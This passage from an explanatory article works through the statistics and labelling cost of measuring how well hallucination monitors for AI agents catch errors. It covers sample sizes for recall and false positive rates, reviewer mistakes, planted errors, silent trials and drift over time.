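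AWS also warns developers against relying on a model's own reports of uncertainty, because the model may sound sure of invented content. The advice is reasonable and fits the experiments. But AWS is describing its own products, and it gives no recall or false positive rate for any of these checks. Customers must also choose their own thresholds, with higher ones for safety-critical work, so they again have to find labelled cases.

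### What it costs to measure a monitor in real use

Measuring recall requires a collection of known hallucinations, so that someone can count how many of them the monitor flagged. The number needed for a 95% margin of error of e is roughly

n = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ e²

If the true recall is about 70%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points requires a sample of 81 hallucinations. When 2% of steps are hallucinated, a reviewer has to label about 4,000 randomly chosen steps to find that many. At one minute per step, the labeling takes about 67 hours. Narrowing the margin to five points takes four times as long.

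The false positive rate is much easier to measure than the miss rate because sound steps are plentiful. If the true rate is 10%, about 385 sound steps are enough to estimate it to within three points. A company can therefore learn quickly how often its monitor interrupts sound steps and still know little about what the monitor misses.

Reviewing only the flagged steps won't solve this, because it doesn't reveal the errors the monitor missed. In the earlier base-rate example, a monitor with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 112 of 1,000 steps and misses six of the 20 errors, which are among the 888 unflagged steps. AWS advises customers to tune their thresholds by reviewing logs of detected hallucinations, but those logs leave out the ones the monitor missed. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed avoid this gap by also sampling outputs with high scores.

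Even then, a small sample can mislead. If a reviewer reads 100 of the 888 unflagged steps and finds no errors, the true error rate among unflagged steps could still be as high as 3%. That would mean about 26 missed errors and a recall of only 35%. Dividing the reviewer's time optimally between flagged and unflagged steps only reduces the total from about 4,000 labels to about 3,700.

When hallucinations are rare, a reviewer's mistakes can make a monitor's measured recall much too low. If a reviewer recognizes all 20 real hallucinations but also wrongly marks 2% of the 980 sound steps, that adds almost 20 false ones. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, the monitor will flag only about two of the false ones, and its measured recall will be 40% instead of 70%. Having a second person read every step the first one marked would remove many of these mistakes with little extra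 work.

Developers can get known hallucinations with less effort by planting errors. A developer could replace a tool's result with an empty string in 81 recorded runs, let the agent continue from there, and measure how often the monitor flags an unsupported answer. This gives a recall figure for that kind of failure within a day or so. The figure doesn't cover failures the developer didn't think of, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

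In a silent trial, the monitor scores every step of the agent's real work but can't interrupt, and the developer records when it would have done so. The developer learns the alarm rate almost at once and can review a sample of the alarms to see how many are right. Some outcomes, such as a rejected insurance request, also become known without a review. Because the monitor never interrupts, it can't spoil any users' runs, but the trial also can't show how many runs the interruptions would rescue or spoil. To measure that, the developer has to turn interruptions on for a share of the tasks.

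The results also go out of date as tasks, prompts and models change, so the developer has to keep labelling new samples. Between samples, the share of steps that the monitor flags can serve as a warning sign that needs no labelling. If it jumps from 11% to 25%, something has changed, but the developer can't tell from the share alone whether the agent is making more mistakes or the scores have shifted.

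Reviewing 400 random steps a month would be affordable for many companies and would keep the estimate of the false positive rate fairly current. But at a 2% base rate, the sample would contain only about eight hallucinations, so a measured recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 32 points either way. Ten months of samples would contain enough hallucinations to estimate recall, as long as the agent stayed the same throughout. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do keep older models running because upgrades break their agents. Keeping the same model would make old labels useful for longer, at least until the tasks change.
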